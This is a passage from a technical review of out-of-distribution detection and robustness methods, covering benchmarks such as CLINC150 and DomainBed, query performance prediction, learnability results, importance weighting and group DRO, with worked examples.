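The geometric scores use measures such as an embedding's distance from the boundaries between classes. The reconstruction scores measure how much of an embedding is lost when it is compressed to the main directions in which normal embeddings vary. The broad pattern for convolutional networks held for all three training methods, though the best-performing individual scores changed.

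Even the number of groups affected how the scores ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied on the far images when the researchers used only two groups, near and far. With three groups, one score performed best on the middle images and two others performed best on the far ones.

They then tried to predict which scores would suit a network without running it on any unusual inputs. They measured how tightly the embeddings of each class cluster, and how closely the class averages line up with the classifier's weights. A predictor fitted on one convolutional design produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each network of another design. The gap in performance between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice, but this compares the best of about eight scores with a single score. Compared with random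 shortlists of the same size, the reduction was about 36% on near and middle images and 65% on far ones. On 47 ImageNet models and on the adapted transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones. The method may help a company that keeps training similar networks, but the company still has to pick one score from the list.

Recent gains on the standard tests are modest. *RankOOD* (2025) reports the best near-OOD result on Tiny ImageNet, where it improved AUROC by 0.5 percentage points and FPR@95 by 4.3 points over the strongest earlier method. Averaged over all its tests, it came second on near-OOD images and third on far ones. On ImageNet, one of the better combinations in Zhang and colleagues' results, ASH on a network trained with mixtures of distorted images, scored 0.822 on near-OOD images and 0.961 on far ones. Newer papers, such as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring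 for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), still test detectors on OpenOOD and compare them with softmax probability. Li and colleagues consider that ten-year-old baseline highly competitive even on the more careful benchmarks.

### Requests that no assistant can handle

For text, a common test is CLINC150, a collection of assistant requests that Larson and colleagues published in 2019. Its intents cover ten domains with 15 intents each, such as setting an alarm in the utility domain and paying a bill in banking. It has 22,500 requests that fit an intent and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that fit none. The out-of-scope requests were originally split into 100 for training, 100 for tuning and 1,000 for testing, according to *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024).

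In 2019, even the best system missed about a third of the out-of-scope requests. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) shows one reason these requests are hard to detect, which is that an intent classifier's softmax probabilities were concentrated near the top of the scale for both known and unknown requests. Energy scores separated the two groups better, and training with some labelled out-of-scope requests pushed the groups' scores further apart.

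The language model in *Agentic Clustering* caught 89% of them, though that improvement comes from a much larger model, not a better score.

In that test, 18% of the requests were out of scope, and 90% of the model's flags were correct. That second figure would be lower in a product where out-of-scope requests are rarer. If they made up only 1% of an assistant's traffic, then out of 10,000 requests the model would correctly flag 89 and, at the same 2.1% rate of false alarms, wrongly flag 211, so only 30% of its flags would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it doesn't depend on how common unusual inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported a measure that takes their frequency into account.

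CLINC150 scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use the dataset differently. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification* puts all 1,200 out-of-scope requests in the test set and runs its tests with 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) also tests single domains, such as travel, where the system has only 15 intents to choose from. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) splits the data again, using 60% for training and 30% for testing. According to *Agentic Clustering*, two earlier papers on grouping requests discarded the out-of-scope ones.

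### Predicting that a search has failed

A search engine has no fixed list of labels, so how unusual a query is doesn't reliably indicate whether a good page exists for it. *Query performance prediction* estimates how good the results are without human judgments or clicks. Some methods use only the query, for example by averaging the rarity of its words, since a rare word narrows a search more than a common one. Others examine the result list.

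Steve Cronen-Townsend, Yun Zhou and Bruce Croft proposed one of the best-known measures, the *clarity score*, in 2002. It compares the words in the top results with the words in the whole collection:

$$\text{clarity}(q) = \sum_w P(w \mid q)\, \log_2 \frac{P(w \mid q)}{P(w \mid C)}$$

$P(w \mid q)$ is the word $w$'s share of the text in the top results, with higher-ranked documents counting for more, and $P(w \mid C)$ is its share of the whole collection. If "visa" makes up 2% of the text in the results and 0.01% of the collection, it adds $0.02 \times \log_2 200$, or about 0.15, to the score. A word equally common in both, such as "the", adds nothing. Results on one subject score high because they repeat the same distinctive words. A jumble of loosely related pages scores low because its word frequencies resemble those of the collection.

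A second measure, *normalised query commitment*, uses only the retrieval scores. It takes the standard deviation of the top $k$ scores and divides it by the score that the whole collection would get as a single document:

$$\text{NQC}(q) = \frac{1}{s(C)} \sqrt{\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th document, $\bar s$ is the average of the top $k$, and $s(C)$ is the score of the collection. Suppose the top five documents score 18, 14, 10, 9 and 9 for one query, and 13, 12, 12, 12 and 11 for another. Both lists average 12. If the collection's score is 4 in each case, the first query gets 0.88 and the second 0.16. The idea is that a good match scores well above documents that only share some words with the query, whereas a failed search returns many documents that match about equally badly.

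Researchers test these measures on queries whose relevant documents are known, checking how closely the predictions correlate with the actual quality of the results. To use a measure as an alarm, a builder can set a threshold based on its values for searches that went well. Like a similarity cutoff, the threshold has to suit the retriever and collection.

Good results can also get a low prediction. A results page that covers both the country and the state of Georgia mixes two vocabularies, so it probably has a lower clarity score than a page about Atlanta alone, even though it is useful to more of the people who searched. A high prediction means only that the results match the query. The satirical page about eating rocks matched its query closely, so a predictor might well have rated that search a success.

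## Why detectors miss the inputs they are meant to catch

A detector should estimate whether an input came from a different source than the training data, but the usual scores measure something else. Logit scores reflect how well the input fits the known labels, and distance scores reflect how far its embedding lies from the training embeddings. Li and colleagues argue that a better formula can't fix this, because training a classifier only on normal examples doesn't require it to compute what a detector needs. They accept that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but claim that some errors will remain whichever score a builder picks.

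### Embeddings that overlap

A classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was about 95% accurate on its own classes. Its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped its embeddings of cats, because training had never required it to distinguish the two, so Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another distance formula wouldn't help, because any formula gives two images with the same embedding the same score.

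To see how much of this happens in larger models, Li's group trained an "oracle" for each one, a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings of normal and OOD images, labeled as such. A real detector never gets those labels, so the researchers treat the oracle's error as a floor, though a more flexible oracle might get somewhat lower. They used ImageNet as the normal data and photographs of other classes, called ImageNet-OOD, as the unusual inputs. The floor fell very slowly as models grew. Even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95, an error of over 5%.

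Real detectors do worse than the oracle because their builders don't know which directions of the embedding matter. On the travel site, visa questions might differ from normal queries in one direction and restaurant questions in another, and a builder with no examples of either can't tell which of several hundred directions to watch. Li and colleagues measured how much this hurts detection on four ImageNet models by keeping only the number of main directions that worked best for each OOD collection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best choice was different for each collection, and directions chosen to catch ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at catching textures and wildlife photographs.

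A builder can recover some of this loss without using unusual examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions of the embeddings in which normal examples vary most, and this broadly improved the scores on convolutional networks. But filtering can't restore a distinction the network never learned.

### Doubtful normal inputs and confident strange ones

A network computes its logits from the embedding, so logit scores miss the same inputs. They can also flag a normal input just because several labels fit it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

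Images of striped textures caused the opposite error. No ImageNet label fits them, yet the models were as confident about them as about normal photographs, and every logit score did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart.

When the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images, detectors based on softmax probability also accepted an average of 66.5% of out-of-distribution images, across 14 models and three collections of such images. Detectors based on the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the probabilities each accepted over 60%.

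The researchers also tested text, using the language model BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The logit scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions. This may not be a fault, because the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training pairs. That makes this covariate shift, and rejecting the pairs would be like rejecting the rambling request for a flight to Osaka. A second collection paired questions with Wikipedia sentences that might or might not answer them. This is a different task, so it is harder to excuse the scores for accepting 83–88% of those pairs.

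### Ensembles, outlier exposure and an extra class

Ensemble detectors flag inputs on which several networks disagree. This disagreement reflects the uncertainty that the training data leaves about the networks' weights, so it should shrink as normal data accumulates. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited normal examples, no uncertainty about a model's weights would remain, and a detector based on that uncertainty would accept every input, even though strange inputs would be as common as before.

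They illustrated this with a single layer trained to sort embeddings of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, estimating a range of plausible weights instead of one set. As they added training images, the range narrowed and detection got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single set of weights. The argument is strongest for a simple model like this one. Deep networks can match one another on every normal input and still differ on others, so a deep ensemble may keep some of its value as data grows. Even so, *Position* (2026), a later paper on uncertainty, also concludes from the literature that separating kinds of uncertainty doesn't give a stable signal when the distribution changes.

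Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about sample outliers, but it can also make the classifier less accurate on unusual inputs from the classes it knows, which detection scores don't measure. Li's group applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on distorted images of the ten known classes and on photographs of them from other collections. A classifier trained to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images will probably be less sure about a blurry dog too. The travel site might catch more visa questions this way but misdirect more customers who phrase flight requests oddly.

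The "other" class that missed hamsters shows how much such a class depends on the outliers used to train it. The classifier had a known class for porcupines, and a hamster is more like a porcupine than like any of the training outliers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found the same dependence for outlier exposure, which performed worse the more the test outliers differed from the training outliers. It gives this as the reason outlier exposure loses its lead on large benchmarks.

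### Modelling the data instead of the labels

If a classifier's training is the problem, a builder could instead train a *generative model* without labels. Such a model learns how probable each possible input is, and the detector would flag inputs with a low probability density as unusual. This idea dates back at least to the 1990s.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Glow, a generative model that can compute an exact density for any image. They reported density in bits per dimension, where each dimension is one colour value and fewer bits mean a more likely image. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs and only 2.389 for images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model rated the average house number more likely by about 3,300 bits. A detector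 built on this density would reject dogs and trucks before it rejected house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model also rated house numbers as more likely, but a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to get the lowest. A toy case helps explain how a strange image can get a high likelihood. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values independently follows a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1. The completely blank image, where every value is zero, has the highest density. But the squares of the values in a real sample add up to about 3,072, so practically no sample is close to blank. Any density threshold low enough to accept real samples would therefore also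 accept the blank image.

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model would be the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs. In their example, inputs are single numbers. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A model that matches the normal data perfectly ranks inputs by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far below 0 fits the normal data very badly, but it ranks inputs from lowest to highest, which gives an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible. The perfect model scores lower because it flags inputs near −2, which are rare but almost never come from the OOD source.

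Something similar happened with real embeddings. Mahalanobis distance relies on a model of how normal embeddings spread around their class averages. When the researchers gradually replaced the measured spread with one that is equal in all directions, the model fitted normal data worse but was better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images.

The best ranking in the one-number example comes from a ratio:

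$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{normal})}{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}$$

The numerator of the ratio can be learned from normal data, but the denominator requires an assumption about what unusual inputs look like. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend such ratios as principled and object to calling them a patch for broken density models. Corrections of this kind can work well. In the 2019 paper on input complexity, adjusting each likelihood for the image's complexity made generative models perform about as well as the best detectors of the time, or better. The builder still has to choose the assumption, though, and one that works for images of house numbers may not work for other inputs.

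### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not, in general, learnable from normal data alone. They call detection learnable if some training procedure gets ever closer to the lowest possible error as normal examples are added, whatever the source of the OOD inputs and however common they are.

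One query is enough to show why. Suppose the travel site's customers sometimes type "how do I cancel", and so do customers of another company who have come to the wrong site. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these queries that come from the second group. If the detector accepts the query with probability $a$, its error rate is

$$(1-\alpha)(1-a) + \alpha a$$

To minimize error, $a$ should be 1 (always accept) when strays are very rare and 0 when nearly all the queries come from strays. The training data contains only normal queries, so it holds no information about $\alpha$, however large it is. The procedure must therefore use the same $a$ in both cases.

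This argument applies only when normal and strange inputs overlap. Without overlap a perfect detector exists, but Fang and colleagues showed that training may still fail to find it. They proved that, for fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Queries of limited length meet that condition, but there are so many possible queries that the result is of little practical use. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the same group proved similar limits for detectors judged by AUROC. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, and that different situations need different ones.

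Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture of Fang's group by showing that a lack of overlap between normal and strange inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable with any kind of detector. But detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ separates the two. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. No strange input is that close, so the detector never accepts one. It also wrongly rejects fewer normal inputs as training examples fill in the space. This method is nearly the same as using the KNN score with $k = 1$. Detection can also be learnable without the gap if the probability distributions are smooth.

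Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such convenient properties. Whether there is a gap also depends on where the builder measures distance. Dogs and cats differ in many ways, but the embeddings of the aeroplane, cat and truck classifier had no gap between them.

### Large pretrained models

Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. A model that has learned about fur, wheels and feathers has more features that can distinguish a dog from a cat. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, a detector using the maximum logit accepted 80.4% of unusual images with ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model.

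Later models have done much better on standard tests. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance, without labels, to embeddings from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. The average AUROC rose from 0.984 for the smallest of three models to 0.994 for the largest, and on the hardest pair of image collections it rose from 0.864 to 0.970. These results are good evidence that distance in embedding space can be useful, and they show that a builder doesn't have to rely on a narrow classifier's embeddings.

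*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that large pretrained models detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than models trained only on ImageNet. But DINOv2 did poorly on certain categories, possibly because its pretraining data contained few examples of them.

Some of the improvement probably comes from familiarity. Li's group saw a sudden jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD among models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the source of ImageNet-OOD's photographs. A company would still benefit from a model whose training already covered visas, but a benchmark of well-known objects may overstate how well the model would handle a product launched last week.

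The results may not carry over to other kinds of data either. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. The best detector that used no unusual examples averaged an AUROC of 0.531, whereas detectors on image benchmarks commonly exceed 0.85.

### Detectors fitted to known outliers

A company that keeps receiving visa questions can collect some and train a detector to catch them. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how well this approach generalizes. They trained detectors on several collections of strange images, then tested them either on other images from the same collections or on a collection left out of training. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

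| What the detector was fitted to | ImageNet, known collections | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, known collections | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Outliers, using 13 summary measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Outliers, using the whole embedding | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The fitted detectors are excellent at catching the kinds of input they were fitted to catch, which may be all the company wants for recurring visa questions. On new collections, most of the gain disappears. With CIFAR-100, the detector that used the whole embedding did worse on a new collection than one that had never used an outlier, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Lee and Kang found that one kind of tuning was harmless, choosing a single constant using a separate validation collection.

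A detector can also score badly because the test labels familiar inputs as unusual. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unusual, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's set of normal examples included them, so the detector correctly accepted them. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the score rose to 0.911. A check for this mistake flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image collections, and that pair is known to be hard, so the mistake is unlikely to explain many published failures.

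Balachandran presents this work as complementary to the critique by Li's group, and the rest of the work largely supports that critique. In 19 correctly built tests, a classifier that learned from strange examples separated them from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the AUROC was 0.88 with examples and between 0.51 and 0.60 without them. In these cases the model had computed much of the necessary information, but a detector fitted only to normal data couldn't pick it out.

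### A million queries

If only 1% of requests were out of scope, most flags would be wrong even for the language model that did so well on CLINC150. A weaker detector would do much worse. Suppose a search engine receives a million queries, 1% of them unusual, and its detector flags 5% of the normal queries and 40% of the unusual ones. Those rates are slightly better than the average for logit scores in the tests by Li's group, but the detector would still flag 49,500 normal queries and only 4,000 unusual ones, missing the other 6,000.

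| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual queries | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Normal queries | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 53,500 flagged queries (7.5%) are unusual, so a reviewer would read about 13 of them for each unusual one. Filtering only slightly lowers the share of unusual queries among those accepted, from 1% to 0.6%.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of queries is unusual and the detector flags a fraction $r$ of those and a fraction $f$ of normal ones, the share of flags that are right is

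$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Lowering $f$ increases the share of correct flags more than raising $r$ does. If a detector caught all 10,000 unusual queries but still flagged 5% of the normal ones, 17% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, a detector that catches 4,000 unusual queries could flag only about 0.4% of the normal ones. However, a stricter threshold lowers both rates, so the builder can't use it to reduce $f$ without also catching fewer unusual queries.

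The calculation also depends on the share of OOD inputs in use, which companies rarely know. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, treats this share as unknown. If 10% of the million queries were unusual, 47% of the flags would be right. If only 0.1% were, the figure would be 0.8%. It is hard to estimate the share from the number of flags, which falls only from 53,500 to 50,350 when the share drops from 1% to 0.1%. A small change in normal traffic could easily hide that difference. To estimate the share, the company would need people to read a random sample of its queries, and at a share of 1%, a sample of a thousand would contain about ten unusual ones.

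## Training models to hold up when the data shift

Detectors miss many unusual inputs, so a company also needs a model that answers as many of them correctly as it can. Researchers call this ability *OOD generalisation*, or robustness. It can help with covariate shift, as in the rambling request for a flight to Osaka, but not with the visa question, which none of the three departments can answer.

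*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shift can damage an input so badly that the task no longer makes sense. If a bad connection cuts a spoken flight request down to "um, Osaka", the customer still wants a flight, but the remaining words don't give the classifier enough information to identify the request, so flagging it is better than guessing.

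### When better detection costs accuracy

Training a classifier to flag strange inputs can make it worse at handling unusual inputs from its own classes, as Li and colleagues found with outlier exposure. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Outlier exposure cut the share of strange images the classifier accepted from 42.0% to 6.6%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 96%, but on photographs with added noise it fell from 87.4% to 72.6%. A company that checked only detection and ordinary accuracy would have missed this drop.

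The two aims conflict when the network's features don't separate outliers from noisy photographs. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the classifier's loss on shifted inputs from known classes:

$$\text{loss} \ge C - \sqrt{2\,(L_{out} - \log K)} - 2d$$

Here $L_{out}$ is the average outlier penalty on strange inputs, and with $K$ classes it is at least $\log K$. The term $d$ measures how differently networks of this kind can behave on the two sorts of input, and $C$ is a constant. As detection training pushes $L_{out}$ down towards $\log K$, the square root shrinks and the lower bound rises. If $d$ is large, the bound is too low to be useful.

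Outlier exposure with a small penalty may be a reasonable compromise. In a separate test, a penalty with a thousandth of the usual weight cut the share of strange images accepted from 35% to 8% and raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. At the usual weight, the share accepted fell to 6%, but the error rate reached 18.5%.

Zhang's group also proposed a network that outputs a range of possible class probabilities. Training widens this range on outliers but keeps its average unchanged. This network accepted only 5.9% of strange images and classified 88.0% of noisy ones correctly, so the conflict between detecting strange images and classifying noisy ones isn't inevitable. The conflict was also much weaker with 200 ImageNet classes, where ordinary outlier exposure hardly changed accuracy on noisy images but didn't improve detection much either. Detectors added to a finished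 network, such as those based on Mahalanobis distance, don't change the labels it predicts.

### Weighting examples by their frequency in use

Suppose voice requests make up 0.1% of the travel site's training data but 2% of its traffic. Ordinary training gives them too little influence. *Importance weighting* corrects this by multiplying each example's penalty by how common that kind of request is in use, divided by how common it is in training.

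The method follows from rewriting the average penalty in use. Let $L(x)$ be the expected penalty on input $x$. Then

$$\sum_x p_{use}(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p_{train}(x)\,\frac{p_{use}(x)}{p_{train}(x)}\,L(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each penalty multiplied by the weight $w(x) = p_{use}(x)/p_{train}(x)$. Under covariate shift, the right answers for a given input stay the same, so $L(x)$ is the same on both sides. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the result to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

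For voice requests the weight is 2%/0.1% = 20, and for typed queries it is 98%/99.9%, or about 0.98. If the site has 50,000 training examples, 50 of them are voice requests. Weighting makes those 50 count as much as 1,000 unweighted examples, but they still contain only 50 examples' worth of information. If the classifier misroutes 15 of them, the estimated error rate is 30%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 different voice requests, the standard error would be 1.4 points. A mislabelled voice request also does 20 times as much damage as it would without weighting.

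The formula divides by zero for a type of query that never appears in training, so no weight exists. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states that the method works only if every input that can occur in use can also occur in training. It also warns that a few examples, or even one, can dominate the result. A common remedy, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 would reduce the weight of 20 to about 4.5, which makes training more stable but corrects only part of the mismatch.

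Builders rarely know the weights in advance, so they have to estimate them by comparing training queries with a sample of queries from use, which doesn't need labels. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting as reducing the whole problem of distribution shift to estimating these weights. They can be very hard to estimate where training examples are scarce, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly.

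Importance weighting can also lose its effect in large neural networks as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that importance weights strongly affected networks early in training, but that after enough training most of them, even ones as extreme as 256 to 1, made no visible difference. Once a network fits every training example, its penalty on each is close to zero, so multiplying that penalty by a weight changes little. Adding a penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on CIFAR-10 images.

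### Training for the worst group

Importance weighting prepares a model for one expected mix of inputs. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, prepares it for any mix of known groups by minimising the penalty on whichever group does worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\bigl[L(f(x), y)\bigr]$$

Suppose one version of the travel classifier misroutes 4% of typed queries and 30% of voice requests, and another misroutes 6% and 12%. If voice requests are 2% of traffic, the first version averages 4.5% error and the second 6.1%, so importance weighting favours the first. Group DRO favours the second because its worst-group error is 12%, compared with 30% for the first. The choice depends on whether the company cares more about the average customer or the customers it serves worst.

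In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) keep a running weight for each group of training examples. After each training step, the weight rises for groups with high penalties, so those groups count for more in the next step. They tested the method on three tasks with a deliberate or accidental shortcut. In one task, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on photographs in which most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group.

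| Task | Rarest group in training | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Waterbirds on land | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | Blond men | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Implied sentences with a word like "never" | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The gains were large, and average accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. But the gains depended on stopping training early or strongly penalising large network weights. Without either, group DRO gave no improvement in classifying hair colour, because the network already fitted every training example in every group.

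Group DRO also requires the builder to label each training example with its group. Visa questions belong to no training group, so it does not help with them. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies a related idea when the builder has several sources of training data and very few unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. It reports an improvement of 38.9% over ordinary training on the bird task, where some older adaptation methods did worse than ordinary training.

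Nobody can list all the shortcuts that a large general model may have learned. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models trained on images and text. It used questions that many different shortcuts can lead a model to answer wrongly, and the best score was 37.9%.

### Changing the examples or the features

*Data augmentation* trains a model on altered copies of each example with the same label. For a set $T$ of alterations, the objective is

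$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\bigl[L(f(t(x_i)), y_i)\bigr]$$

If a model trains on copies of a dog photograph with random backgrounds, grass no longer helps it predict the label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore describes augmentation as "feature removal" and notes that it helps with a shift only if the builder happens to remove the features that vary. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to give every training photograph four new backgrounds. The travel site could similarly use a language model to rewrite typed queries as rambling speech.

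Altering a training example must not change the right answer. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a 9 labelled "6", and rewording a request for a flight so that it becomes a complaint about one can also leave the example with the wrong label.

*Invariant risk minimisation* tries to find stable features from the data instead. It needs training data from several environments, such as photographs from different collections, and splits the model into a part $\phi$ that computes features and a simple classifier $w$ that uses them:

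$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{where } w \text{ is the best classifier on } \phi \text{ in every environment } e$$

$R_e$ is the average penalty in environment $e$. Suppose that in one collection 90% of dogs and 10% of cats are on grass, and in another 60% and 40%. In the first, grass multiplies the odds that the animal is a dog by 9, and in the second by only 1.5. No single classifier can use grass in the best way for both, so the condition rules grass out. A feature such as the shape of the muzzle meets the condition if it is equally informative in both collections. But if the proportions of dogs and cats on grass are the same in all the training collections, the method does not rule grass out.

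Researchers often test the idea on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in training but not in the same way in the test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that with 500 training examples, accuracy was 72.0% for invariant risk minimisation, 69.0% for ordinary training and 82.0% for a model trained on grey digits. With 2,000 examples, it was 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%. Colour is an easy case because it is a simple signal that changes a lot between environments. The paper argues that subtle shifts spread over many features can be much harder to remove.

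### How hard ordinary training was to beat

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training on several domains and predicting on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with ordinary training on their benchmark *DomainBed*, which has seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and gave every method the same network designs and the same number of attempts at choosing its settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

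Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The best method, which matches the average and spread of features across domains, got 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation got 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ordinary training's strength partly to careful tuning, strong data augmentation and a larger network than earlier papers had used.

How the researchers chose each method's settings also mattered. On ColoredMNIST, invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training both scored about 52% when the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. When they used labelled data from the hidden domain, which a builder wouldn't have in real use, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So the method could learn to ignore colour, but the researchers couldn't identify the settings that made it do so from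 the training domains alone.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason for the disappointing results. Many methods add a penalty to the usual training objective, and balancing the two can make a model fit its training data worse, which then hurts its performance on both familiar and shifted data.

Newer methods outperform earlier ones by starting from large pretrained models and trying to preserve what those models have learned. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a model that learns to place images and their captions close together, on five DomainBed collections. They also split the test images by how close CLIP had placed each one to the text of its correct label before any further training. The table gives average accuracy.

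| Training after CLIP's pretraining | All test images | Images close to their label | Images far from their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained model | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO and MPA, a combination of older methods | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

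Ordinary fine-tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy on new domains. Even on images that CLIP did not match closely with their labels, the better methods scored about 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but almost 19 points lower than a model that had trained on the test domain. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new features that transfer.

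In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 7,402 networks on combinations of data such as video, sound and text. They describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal, which fits their test on judging the sentiment of video clips, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. The gain was larger on diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. Choosing a method is a bigger problem for builders, because the one that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motors. Training on the new motor conditions scored 99.9%, far above all the methods.

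### Measuring robustness

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, measures robustness to damaged images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths to ImageNet's test photographs. For each kind, researchers add up a model's error rates over the five strengths and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. Averaging these ratios keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. The test is controlled and repeatable, but a model trained on blurred images is already prepared for part of it.

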